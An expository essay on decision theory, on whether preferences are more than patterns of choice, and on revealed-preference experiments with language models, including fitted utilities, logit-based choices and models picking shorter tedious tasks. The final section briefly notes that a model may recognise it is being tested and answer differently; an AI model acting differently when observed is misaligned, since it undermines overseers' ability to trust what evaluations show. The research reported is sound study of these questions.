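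Once an agent has received the message, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. It therefore pays, however well it knows its own urges. A causal agent refuses, because paying can't undo a scandal. A functional agent also refuses, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain for a similar case about termites. On average, an agent disposed to refuse will lose $0.6 million, while one disposed to pay will lose $100.2 million because it gets the message whenever there is no scandal.

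### Copies, and boxes the agent can see into

Another test pairs the agent with a copy of herself. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent and her psychological twin each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs match Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. An evidential agent therefore cooperates if she thinks the chance that they will choose alike is above 0.5005. A causal agent defects, and a functional agent cooperates because the twin computes the same function.

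The observer can also change how the predictor works while keeping its accuracy and the payoffs the same. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's decision function, so a functional agent would apparently take both boxes. An evidential agent who knows she is Scottish should also take both, because her choice then gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The test can distinguish the two agents only if the predictor uses something she doesn't know about herself, such as a genetic marker. The tickle defence could then apply again if the marker works through feelings she can notice.

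A further variant makes both boxes transparent. The predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. When it is full, evidential and causal agents take both boxes because they can see the million. A functional agent takes only the second, because if her function returned "both" for a full box, the predictor would probably have left it empty. At 99 per cent accuracy, agents who would take only the full box average $990,010 (including the $1,000 they get when it is empty), and agents who would take both average $11,000.

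MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace this result to updatelessness, a feature that evidential and causal agents could also have. An *updateless* agent chooses a whole policy and judges it without taking into account what she has already seen, whereas an ordinary, updating agent chooses an act based on what she has seen. The functional theory of Yudkowsky and Soares is updateless. Combining this distinction with the three suppositions gives six theories.

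| Theory | Opaque box | Copy | Full transparent box | Kitten | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One | Cooperate | Both | Leave | Pay |
| Causal | Both | Defect | Both | Pet | Refuse |
| Functional | One | Cooperate | One | Pet | Refuse |
| Updateless evidential | One | Cooperate | One | Leave | Refuse |
| Updateless causal | One | Defect | One | Pet | Refuse |
| Updating functional | One | Cooperate | Both | Pet | Refuse |

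The copy, full box and kitten cases are enough to separate all six. But if we discard the kitten case because of the tickle defence, we can't tell a functional agent from an updateless evidential one, since they agree in every other case in the table. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional theory.

The full box is also hard to use as a test, because agents who would take both boxes rarely see a full one. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, they see it once in a hundred attempts. The rest of the time the box is empty, and all six kinds of agent take both. In MacAskill's extreme version, a functional agent takes a box with a live bomb in it to save $100, but she faces that choice only if the predictor makes a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. Asking for a binding answer before the prediction doesn't help. Yudkowsky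 and Soares note that a causal agent would then commit to one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it.

### When a causal agent takes one box

The table assumes that the agent has only the goals stated in the problem and believes its description of the predictor. A causal agent with other goals or beliefs can make the same choices an evidential agent would.

Suppose a causal agent enjoys leaving the $1,000 behind and would pay up to *b* dollars to do so. She takes one box if *b* is more than 1,000. An observer can detect this taste by replacing the predictor with a coin toss, because an evidential agent will then take both boxes while the causal agent will still take one. However, if the value of her pleasure varied with the predictor's accuracy *q* and always equaled (2*q* − 1) × $1,000,000, she would match the evidential agent at every accuracy and for any amount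 in the transparent box. To exclude such a taste, the observer has to limit what her utilities can depend on, as with redescribed options.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) gives more natural examples. Two prisoners who are clones each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A causal agent who cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own compares the total years. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. She therefore stays silent, as a functional agent would. Similarly, a proud causal agent may refuse to pay a blackmailer even when paying would be cheaper. But Schwarz's sympathetic, proud agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so an observer who tests several kinds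 of case can often identify her as a causal agent.

Unusual beliefs can have the same effect. A causal agent who believes that taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to have filled it uses the same probabilities as an evidential agent. To tell them apart, the observer could ask each agent to bet on whether somebody else's opaque box is full after an unforeseen accident forces that person to take only that box. The causal agent will bet that it is full because she believes in backward causation, while an evidential agent without that belief will ignore the forced choice.

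Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, would question whether these are two kinds of agent. He proposes that our beliefs about causes must, by definition, constrain the conditional credences we act on. On this view, someone who rationally takes one box in the more supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem thinks causation is strange there. Price sides with causal theorists in more realistic cases, so his agent would take one box in those supernatural versions and also pet the kitten, which is the pattern we took as a sign of functional decision theory.

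Other philosophers think causal and evidential agents disagree because they have different beliefs about their own choices. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* describes a proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour that everyone should use conditional probabilities. In their view, causal agents condition on an intervention that makes them take one box, while evidential agents condition only on taking one box. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern argues that an agent may also be rationally unsure whether her choice is an intervention.

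Let *i* be her credence that she is intervening, which is the same whichever option she takes. At 99 per cent accuracy, one box is better if (1 − *i*) × 980,000 is greater than 1,000, so she takes one box even if she is 99.8 per cent sure that she is intervening. If she is half sure, she takes both boxes only when the transparent box holds more than $490,000. An evidential agent who thought the predictor was 74.5 per cent accurate would switch at the same point. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to measure separately how accurate she thinks the predictor is, perhaps by letting her bet on other people's boxes.

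Some defenders of one-boxing say that an agent can't be sure she isn't the predictor's simulation of herself. A causal agent who accepted this and cared about the real agent's money would take one box if she thought the chance that she was the simulation was above about one in a thousand. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) rejects the idea because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious and the agent knows that she is conscious. An observer still has to consider it, since the agent may believe that she could be the simulation.

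Checking whether her preferences are consistent wouldn't show which decision theory she follows. James Joyce proved a general representation theorem that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, yields either evidential or causal decision theory, depending on how we interpret its probabilities. The observer needs independent evidence about her goals and beliefs, and can't get it by assuming one of the theories being tested.

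### Which function is the agent computing?

For functional decision theory, the observer also needs to know what else the agent thinks depends on her decision function. If she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, she may be following causal decision theory, or she may be following functional decision theory and think the predictor isn't computing her function. If the observer can freely choose which dependencies to attribute to her, functional decision theory will fit whether she takes one box or both.

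According to MacDermott and colleagues, we can estimate an evidential agent's probabilities by watching similar agents choose. We can estimate a causal agent's probabilities by assigning acts to people at random, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. Nobody knows of a similar experiment for functional decision theory. If two calculators compute the same sum and we break one so that it displays 7337, the other still displays 7336, so we don't learn what either would display if the sum itself were different.

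MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might compute the negative of each sum, or people in that country might use the minus sign to mean "positive", in which case it computes the same sums as ours. MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't determine which interpretation is right. He argues that whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm likewise depends on how we interpret its symbols, so functional theory recommends taking one box on some interpretations and both on others.

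The calculator example doesn't quite prove this. Even if the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum, its display still depends on the sum, and an agent who follows functional decision theory could take that into account. MacAskill's more general worry is harder to answer. If we may interpret physical states however we like, almost any process computes almost any function. He imagines that part of the US economy happens to match the agent's algorithm. She would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her decision, though the economy is plainly irrelevant to which box she should take.

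In a reply to MacAskill, Abram Demski agrees that a good account of computation must exclude such cases, but says we need one for other reasons too. For example, if whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain computes, there must be a fact about what its brain computes. Demski also suggests that these dependences could be subjective, like credences. This would make things easier for the observer, who would need to know only which things the agent treats as computing her function. But if she bet on one calculator's output after seeing the other's, her bets would reveal only that she expects the two to agree. She would also expect this if she thought they were merely correlated.

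A related objection is that a tiny change could reverse the agent's choice. MacAskill describes a process that starts out like the parasite and gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point, a functional agent switches from taking both boxes to taking one. Demski replies that such switches happen under every decision theory when two options are nearly equal. The reply works if the agent can be partly sure, say 40 per cent, that the process computes her function, because the value of taking one box can then rise smoothly. It doesn't work if the process either computes her function or doesn't, and she always knows which.

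### Supposing a different kind of agent

The functional agent's supposition is also odd. If her function returns "one box", that is a mathematical fact, so to consider taking both boxes she has to suppose something impossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that proponents of functional decision theory admit they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so if the function had returned "both", the opaque box would have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars.

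Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But those mathematicians don't yet know which one is impossible, whereas a functional agent who has worked out that she will take one box knows that taking two is impossible.

Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose instead that she is *the kind of agent who chooses A* in this problem. This supposition is possible, since some possible agents take one box and others take both, and it doesn't require a fact about which algorithm she runs. If she were the kind of agent who takes one box, a predictor who had examined her would probably have filled that box.

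Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They object that the predictor studied her actual function, so she would still have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function had behaved differently. The objection seems right if the predictor worked out her choice without examining her. If it did examine her, she can suppose that she was already a different kind of agent at the time, and the prediction then changes through ordinary causes.

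An agent who supposed this only about herself would match the table's updateless causal row, so she would defect against her copy. MacDermott and colleagues describe how we could estimate her probabilities by randomly assigning people decision rules instead of acts.

Schwarz's own counterexample to functional theory could also distinguish her from a functional agent. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and used functional theory. If the theory's output were "don't", he might never have been born, so he has children if he follows functional theory. If he instead supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who doesn't have children, his father still had him, so he stays childless.

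## Are preferences anything more than patterns of choice?

Someone who asks which decision theory an agent follows usually assumes that something about the agent besides her choices makes one answer right. Behaviourists, by contrast, think her preferences are only patterns in what she chooses or would choose. Critics object that preferences of this kind can't explain anything.

### The explanatory objection

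Suppose an economist says the worker took *b* because she preferred it. If preferring *b* to *c* is nothing more than choosing *b* over *c*, then the economist has said that the worker chose *b* because she chose *b*. As Beck sets out the objection, an event can't cause itself, yet economists often cite preferences as causes of choices.

Ken Binmore, a game theorist who treats utilities as summaries of choices, accepts that preferences understood this way don't explain choices. In a passage that Vredenburgh quotes, he imagines Pandora choosing *b* over *a*, and calls the idea that she did so because *b* had more utility the "Causal Utility Fallacy". He even denies that she chose *b* because she preferred it, since in his view we say she prefers *b* because she chose it. He defends the theory as a way of predicting choices, which doesn't require explaining them.

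But a summary of Pandora's past choices is no guide to her future ones unless something about her stays the same. An observer who expects her to take *b* again next week is assuming that whatever made her take it this week will persist.

Mentalists about preference think a preference is a state of mind. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) takes a preference to be an agent's ranking of options as she understands them. The ranking is *total*, meaning that, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, everything that influences her choice does so by influencing the ranking. If Jill ranks holidays only by how much she would enjoy them, but also cares what her uncle would like, that ranking is partial and may not match her choice.

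This avoids the circle, but the explanation may still be shallow. If a preference reflects everything relevant, then "she chose *b* because she preferred it" will be true of nearly every choice, as Beck points out. Hausman agrees that a theory that added nothing to this would be trivial. Economists avoid the problem by deriving preferences among actions from beliefs and from preferences among the actions' consequences. For example, someone's vote for candidate P over Q helps us predict her vote between R and S only if it is evidence of which policies and personalities she likes.

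Dietrich and List defend mentalism by comparing economics with physics. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories require them, although nobody sees an electron directly. The best theories of economic decisions contain functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. If economics is a normal science, we should provisionally take these functions to stand for something real. Playing a certain role, such as motivating action, is at least a sign of a mental state, so we should take the functions to stand for mental states.

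A behaviourist can accept most of this. The worker's disposition to choose *b* over *c* is a real feature of her, and a ranking could represent that disposition. Dietrich and List themselves note that when an agent's choices are perfectly consistent and cover every menu, the ranking adds no information to the choice function. Physicists have better evidence for electrons because electrons affect many kinds of experiment. The comparison with preferences would be more convincing if preferences also had effects outside choice, for example on what people feel and report.

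### Explanation without causes

In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) replies that the objection depends on a view of explanation that behaviourists should reject. She recommends *unificationism*, the view that we explain facts by deriving many of them from a few general patterns.

A ranking summarizes the worker's choices compactly. Ten jobs can form 1,013 menus of two or more, and recording her choice from each menu separately takes about 2,290 binary digits. If her choices follow a strict ranking, 22 digits are enough, because there are only 3,628,800 rankings of ten jobs. An economist who cites her ranking is therefore doing much more than repeating that she chose *b*.

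This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't explain what causes the choices. Similarly, a formula can compress centuries of high tides into a few numbers without explaining that the moon's gravity moves the water.

### Schelling's dogs and cats

In a later defence, Vredenburgh argues that preferences can be causes if we identify them with dispositions rather than individual choices. The worker can be disposed to take *b* over *c* when she has neither offer, just as salt is soluble even when it is dry. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, also treats preferences as dispositions, but ones that depend on beliefs. He repeats Molière's joke about explaining that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This explanation doesn't tell us how opium works, but it does tell us that the opium, rather than the late hour, was responsible and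 that another dose would probably do the same.

Vredenburgh's main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal has a threshold, the lowest share of its own kind it will accept among its neighbours. With a threshold of 0.4 and eight neighbours, a dog stays if four of them are dogs and moves if only three are. Dissatisfied animals move to the nearest empty square that satisfies them. If the groups are about the same size and everyone has the same threshold, the grid stays mixed when the threshold is below one-third and becomes segregated when it is above.

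Lowering all the thresholds from 0.4 to 0.3 would make the segregation disappear, so by Woodward's standard the thresholds are among its causes, even though they are just rules about when to stay and when to move. Vredenburgh accepts that an agent's reasons often explain a single move better, but her claim is about patterns made up of many choices.

She gives three conditions under which dispositions may explain such patterns better than psychology does. The first is that different states of mind produce the same disposition, and the pattern would be the same whichever state produced it. One dog may dislike cats, while another likes a mixed street as long as at least 40 per cent of its neighbours are dogs. Describing their thoughts would add detail that makes no difference to where they end up.

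The second condition is that we can't separate the agent's contribution from that of its surroundings. Herbert Simon described an ant zigzagging home across a beach, and remarked that the complexity of its path came from the beach. The third condition is that the surroundings leave the agent little freedom. A firm in a competitive market has to pursue profit to survive, so its position in the market explains its behaviour whatever its managers think.

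The first condition depends on which changes we want to explain. Suppose half the dogs move because they dislike cats, and half because they fear their homes will lose value. If the council guarantees house prices, only the second half will become more tolerant. The dogs' thresholds explained the old pattern, but an observer who knew only those thresholds couldn't predict the effect of the guarantee. Vredenburgh could reply that the dogs' full dispositions include what they would do with a guarantee. That seems right, but the easiest way to learn what they would do is to find out why they move.

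### Changing one choice and nothing else

Beck argues that behaviourists can't use Woodward's account of causation in this way. Suppose a man chooses coffee over tea. He is then offered two tickets, one that wins a coffee if a coin lands heads and one that wins a tea if it lands heads, and he chooses the coffee ticket. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom requires anyone who has one of these preferences to have the other, and Beck reports that Hausman takes the first to determine the second. If preferences are choices, a behaviourist who wants to keep this causal claim must say that the first choice causes the second.

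Beck draws three causal graphs, in which the "mechanism" is everything inside the man that produces his choices:

| Graph | What affects the second choice | Result of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mechanism, which also produces the first choice | Changing the mechanism changes both choices |
| 2 | The mechanism and the first choice | If we change only the first choice to tea, the mechanism still favours the coffee ticket, while the first choice favours the tea ticket |
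| 3 | The first choice alone | If we change the first choice to tea, he takes the tea ticket |

Beck thinks only the first graph is believable. In that graph, we change the man's preference by changing the mechanism. To change only his choice, we would have to leave the mechanism alone. Beck illustrates this with a scene from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* in which a lemonade seller keeps reaching for his own hat and ending up with another. If we interfered with the man's hand in the same way, so that he picked up the tea, we wouldn't expect him to start wanting tea tickets.

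The second graph isn't strictly contradictory, since an equation can specify what happens when two causes conflict. The third graph also allows for a mechanism, which could affect the second choice through the first, as in someone who always sticks with whatever he had last time. But few people choose like that. Both graphs also fail as general accounts of preference because most of a choice function consists of choices the agent never makes, and a choice that never happens can't cause another one.

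Beck considers a reply based on *supervenience*, the relation in which one set of facts can't change without a change in another. We can't raise a gas's temperature while holding the motion of its molecules fixed, and Woodward argues that tests of causation shouldn't require us to. If the man's choice supervened on the mechanism, changing the choice would also change the mechanism, and both choices would change together. Beck answers that the mechanism causes the choice and can sometimes stay the same when the choice changes, as in the film. He adds that a behaviourist who gave this reply would struggle to distinguish the view from *functionalism*, which identifies mental states by their causal roles.

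His argument works against anyone who identifies a preference with an actual choice, but much less well against Vredenburgh's dispositions. In the causal model of the worker, her disposition was the whole equation for her choice, and accepting *c* in her name overrode that equation only once. Someone who believes in dispositions can likewise agree that moving the man's hand doesn't change his preference. To change his disposition, we would have to change the mechanism behind his choices, just as we make glass less fragile by changing its structure. His two choices would then change together, as in the first graph.

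One answer to Beck's question about functionalism is that we can't tell from a disposition whether one inner state produces the choices or a hundred unrelated ones do. Owens (2014) goes further and argues that ascribing a disposition doesn't pick out an inner state with a causal role at all, though it can still give a causal explanation.

Beck also thinks behaviourists must give up a useful kind of explanation, which cites a general property to narrow down the possible causes. If a utility function fits a large set of someone's choices, we can rule out any mechanism that would have produced only some of them. But a disposition narrows down the causes in the same way, since something that dissolves in water can't have the structure of glass.

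### Tony, Vince and the Christmas fair

Guala describes two men who don't give money to their neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony believes that nobody else will give, and regrets that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did. Guala uses the case to show that we can't tell from behaviour alone what kind of game each man is playing.

We could distinguish the two men by telling them that the neighbours had raised all but the last £10, since Tony would presumably pay it and Vince wouldn't. To find out what kind of game Tony is in, we could tell him that the neighbours had raised the full amount. He would keep his money if he just wants the fair, but give anyway if he wants to do his share when others do theirs. Beck interprets him in the second way, as someone following a social norm.

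So Tony and Vince have different choice functions, as long as we include choices made with different beliefs. Thoma would allow this, but Guala thinks a behaviourist can't.

Beck replies that Tony's regret is evidence about his preferences before anyone has run these tests, and that behaviourists can't easily explain why. They could learn from experience that people who express regret usually give when others do, without knowing why. But the natural explanation is that Tony's desire for the fair causes both his regret and his willingness to give. The mentalist has the better account here, because the preference affects something other than choice.

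Additional menus can reveal some other hidden differences. People at risk of a disease sometimes avoid being tested for it, perhaps because they don't trust the test or would rather not know. Salonia's *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* gives conditions under which an observer can identify both the beliefs and the preferences of people whose well-being depends directly on what they believe. The observer does this from their choices among menus that will be available later.

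Two agents can make the same pattern of choices even though different changes would be needed to alter it. Guala imagines someone choosing between three cars. Car X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. If he always picks the car that is better on more attributes, his choices form a cycle. A hiring committee that votes on pairs of candidates can produce the same cycle even if each member's ranking is consistent. Helping the buyer weigh the attributes might make his choices consistent, but the committee would have to change its voting procedure. An observer who knew only the choices from the three pairs couldn't tell which remedy to use.

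### The woman with the notebook

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass as intelligent in any conversation of a given length. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine wouldn't be intelligent, however well it talked, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

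Such a table is much easier to build for choices. Suppose the worker compares jobs and takes the one she likes best. Another woman has no interest in any of the jobs but carries a notebook with 1,013 rows, one for each menu, and takes whichever job it lists for that menu. If the notebook lists the worker's favorite job from each menu, the two women have the same choice function.

An eleventh job, or news that *b*'s office is about to close, would expose the second woman, because the notebook has no row for either. But whoever wrote the notebook could have added rows for any jobs and news that the observer decided on in advance. The observer might also time the women, expecting the worker to hesitate when two jobs are almost equally good, but the notebook could include a column of waiting times. Some notebook could reproduce whatever behaviour the observer plans to record, so the two women,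 unlike Tony and Vince, need not differ in what they would do.

They do differ in how the choices would change if we altered something inside the process. Suppose the worker's favourite job drops to the bottom of her ranking. Her choice changes on all 511 menus that contain it. If we alter one row of the notebook, the other woman's choice changes on one menu. We would have to rewrite 511 rows to match the effect of that single change in the worker's tastes.

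Physical limits also help the observer rule out a memorized list of choices. With 300 jobs there are about 10⁹⁰ menus, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could carry a notebook that lists a choice for each. Someone who chose consistently from menus drawn at random from so many jobs must be using a shorter method, though she needn't be comparing how much she likes them.

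If someone had filled in the notebook's rows at random, the chance that they would fit a strict ranking would be about 1 in 2²²⁶⁸, so we can be sure that its author had a ranking or copied one. The notebook may serve someone else's preference, just as the rock serves the preference of the plumber who chose it to block a pipe.

None of this refutes a behaviourist who means only the economist's technical notion of preference. They can say that the woman with the notebook prefers *b* to *c*, just as a committee can prefer one candidate to another. But as with the employer who hired the first good candidate, her complete choice function does not show how she decides. Dietrich and List cite a distinction between *paramorphic* models, which get the choices right, and *homeomorphic* models, which also match the process behind them. A model in which the woman with the notebook compares jobs is only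 paramorphic.

### What else counts as evidence?

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's preferences are anything more than patterns in its choices, and their answers affect what an observer should look for. David Lewis and Daniel Dennett are both *interpretivists*, who hold that an agent's beliefs and desires are whatever a good interpretation would attribute to it, but they have different standards for a good interpretation.

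| View | What it takes to prefer *b* to *c* | Evidence beyond choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional behaviourism | Being disposed to choose *b* over *c* | Anything that helps predict choices |
| Functionalism | Having a state with the right causal role | Reports, feelings, and how the agent's states affect one another |
| Lewis's interpretivism | The best interpretation of all the physical facts about the agent includes this preference | Any physical fact, including the agent's history and how others of its kind work |
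| Dennett's interpretivism | Attributing the preference is part of a successful way of predicting the agent | Anything that improves the predictions |
| Realism about inner causes | Having a particular inner state that ranks *b* above *c* and helps to cause choices | The agent's internal workings, and the results of changing them |

A functionalist would probably deny that the woman with the notebook prefers *b*, because she has no state that would combine with her beliefs about the jobs to produce a choice and also make her pleased to get *b* or sorry to lose it. Functionalists don't care what such a state is made of. Dietrich and List explain a cat's arrival in the kitchen by its desire to eat and its belief that there is food there. If the cat smelled food in the living room instead, we could easily revise this explanation, whereas one in terms of its nerve cells would be hopelessly complicated.

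Guala thinks this version of mentalism is too weak to settle the economists' dispute. Behavioural economists want their colleagues to study the psychology of decisions, while functionalism was supposed to let us understand minds without studying their internal workings. In his view, economists explain behaviour by preferences, and psychologists explain the preferences. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *prospect theory*, for example, has a utility function that falls more steeply for losses than it rises for gains. Psychology and neuroscience may explain why human preferences have this shape, but an organisation could have preferences with the same shape for other reasons. Hausman accepts that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in Guala's sense, but limits his own account to people.

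Dennett would be more willing to say that the woman with the notebook has preferences. He counts a pattern as real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing them, and her ranking takes 22 digits instead of 2,290. What goes on inside her matters to him only if it improves our predictions. If two interpretations predict equally well, there may be no fact about which is right. This is uncomfortable in the case of the cat, because there may then be no fact about whether it likes the kitchen or hates it and always does what is worst for itself.

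Realists about inner causes can say that one of these interpretations is true. They also have a clear test for the notebook, which is to change a single state and see how many choices change with it. But their view may imply that people have few of the preferences economists attribute to them. According to Beck, Thoma argues that there is little evidence that people form an attitude as detailed as "coffee when I have no important meeting, tea when I do". On a quiet day, the woman who drank tea before her meeting may think only that she likes coffee. Beck, who leans towards functionalism, suggests that the preference could be the whole process that leads to her choice, including parts that are inactive on an ordinary day.

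Lewis's interpretivism draws on the widest evidence. He called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons" (quoted by Dietrich and List), but he thought that to interpret people correctly, as well as looking at their choices, we have to assume that they mostly believe what their evidence supports and want the sorts of things we might want in their place. These assumptions favour interpreting a cat as liking kitchens rather than as hating them and always defeating its own aims.

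Lewis still allowed exceptions. He argued that someone can be in pain even if the pain doesn't make him wince or groan, as long as he is in the state that makes most people do so. The same reasoning could apply to the man who always picks whatever will make him least happy. A behaviourist has to say that he prefers what he picks, but Lewis's approach lets us say that he prefers what he turns down, if the state that leads other people to choose an option leads him to avoid it. We could learn this by studying other people, though none of his own choices would reveal it.

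## What do repeated choice tests show about language models?

Ten job offers can form 1,013 menus. A language model can choose from all of them in an afternoon, while an observer sees a worker choose from only one or two. Each menu goes into a new conversation, so the model has no memory of its earlier choices, and its weights (the numbers set by training) are the same every time. An observer therefore doesn't have to assume, as with a worker, that its tastes stayed the same from one year to the next. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, collected some 50,000 choices from twenty models for about $800. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests that the huge number of possible menus, which limits such tests on people, may be an advantage with models because their answers are so cheap.

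Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, now long obsolete, a series of budgets to divide, and that its average efficiency index was above 0.997, where 1 means no detectable waste. But there were few budgets and each covered only two goods, so longer preference cycles had little chance to appear.

Even after the model is restarted, the wording of a menu or the order of its options can affect the choice. The model may also recognise that it is in an experiment and answer differently than it otherwise would. In many of these studies, the choice also has no consequences. Nobody is saved when the model picks "1,000 people saved" over "60 people saved", so the observer has only sampled answers to hypothetical questions.

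### Fitting a utility function to pairs

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and fitted a utility function to the answers. The statistical model behind the fit goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random number, drawn afresh from a bell curve every time the outcome appears on a menu. If outcome *x* has mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and *y* has mean μᵧ and variance σᵧ², then

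$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. The resulting distances measure how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, which need not be how much it would give up to get it.

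Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used this method on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They tested four kinds of outcome: saving people of a given religion, saving people of a given nationality, saving animals of a given species, and adopting a given policy. For each kind, they compared between 136 and 168 outcomes and held out 5 per cent of the pairs to test the fit. The fitted utilities predicted the held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. The lowest accuracy for any one model on any one kind of outcome was 0.889.

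Some of these predictions were easy. Most of the outcomes included a number, and the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group, so a choice between 1,000 Buddhists and one Hindu tests little beyond counting. But accuracy was still 0.921 for the policies, which had no numbers attached. The models were also consistent about more unusual comparisons. Two of them ranked saving one artificial intelligence at the bottom of the animal list, level with saving one cockroach.

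Zhou and Ackerman showed each pair in both orders, which keeps the order from distorting the ranking but can also hide its influence. If a model always chose the first option, it would pick each outcome in a pair half the time, and it would look indifferent between all outcomes in the fit.

### Reading preferences from token scores

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the effect of order directly. A language model writes by giving a score, called a *logit*, to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It then picks a token at random, using the formula that Cao and colleagues used for an agent that usually, but not always, takes the better action, with logits in place of the values of the actions. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster made twelve models answer "A" or "B" in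 a single token and treated the logits of the two labels as the utilities of the two options. They read the logits of seven open-weight models and estimated the preferences of five proprietary ones from repeated answers.

We can interpret anything a model might write in response to a single menu by assigning scores to the options, just as some utility function fits any policy. This interpretation is informative only if the difference between two options' scores stays the same when the menu changes.

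Buchanan and Foster had language models choose between pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. After correcting for the order of the options, they found that every model favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk than the other. When a model's choices from two pairs implied a choice from a third, the model made that choice between 86 and 100 per cent of the time.

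The models did much worse when the two options were the same portfolio. A chooser that ignored labels and order would give each label half the probability, but nine of the twelve models put over 95 per cent on one label, on average. Buchanan and Foster call this harmless, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. It could still matter when two portfolios are nearly equally good. Suppose a model adds 3 to the logit of whichever option comes first, and portfolio *x* is otherwise worth 1 more than *y*. The first option then leads by 4 when it is *x* and by 2 when it is *y*, so the model usually chooses whichever comes first. The correction takes half the difference, (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which correctly shows that the content favours *x*. But an observer who used that figure to predict the choice when *y* came first would wrongly expect *x*.

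Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both of the others also changed the odds between those two. A score of 1 on this test means the odds didn't change. The models' averages ranged from 0.92 down to 0.12, and a score of 0.12 on a single comparison would mean the odds had changed by a factor of about 15. Economists call this a failure of the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but the condition tested here is stricter than Sen's property alpha, because it can fail even when the ranking stays the same. If the odds of *x* over *y* fall from 30:1 to 2:1, for example, the model still usually chooses *x*. So the models' rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences was quite unstable.

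To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). Consider a portfolio with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and another with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. The riskier one is better if β is below 6/908, or about 0.0066. By these estimates, Qwen would usually take the risky portfolio and Ministral the safe one, although the investor had given them identical instructions.

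These answers came from models that did no reasoning before they chose. Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues (2026) in which models that used more tokens for reasoning satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms substantially more often.

### Tasks the model then has to do

Wang and colleagues made each model carry out the task it chose, so that its choices would not be merely hypothetical. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 10 or 20 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Most models were more likely to choose the shorter version for tedious tasks like this one than for creative tasks of similar length, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

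In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. For the rest, the researchers let models write about whatever they liked, then worked out what question would have prompted each piece. Nearly every model liked these "leisure" questions best. Requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations were unpopular with all twenty models. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A 600-point gap means the model would choose a question from its favourite category over one from its least favourite about 97 per cent of the time.

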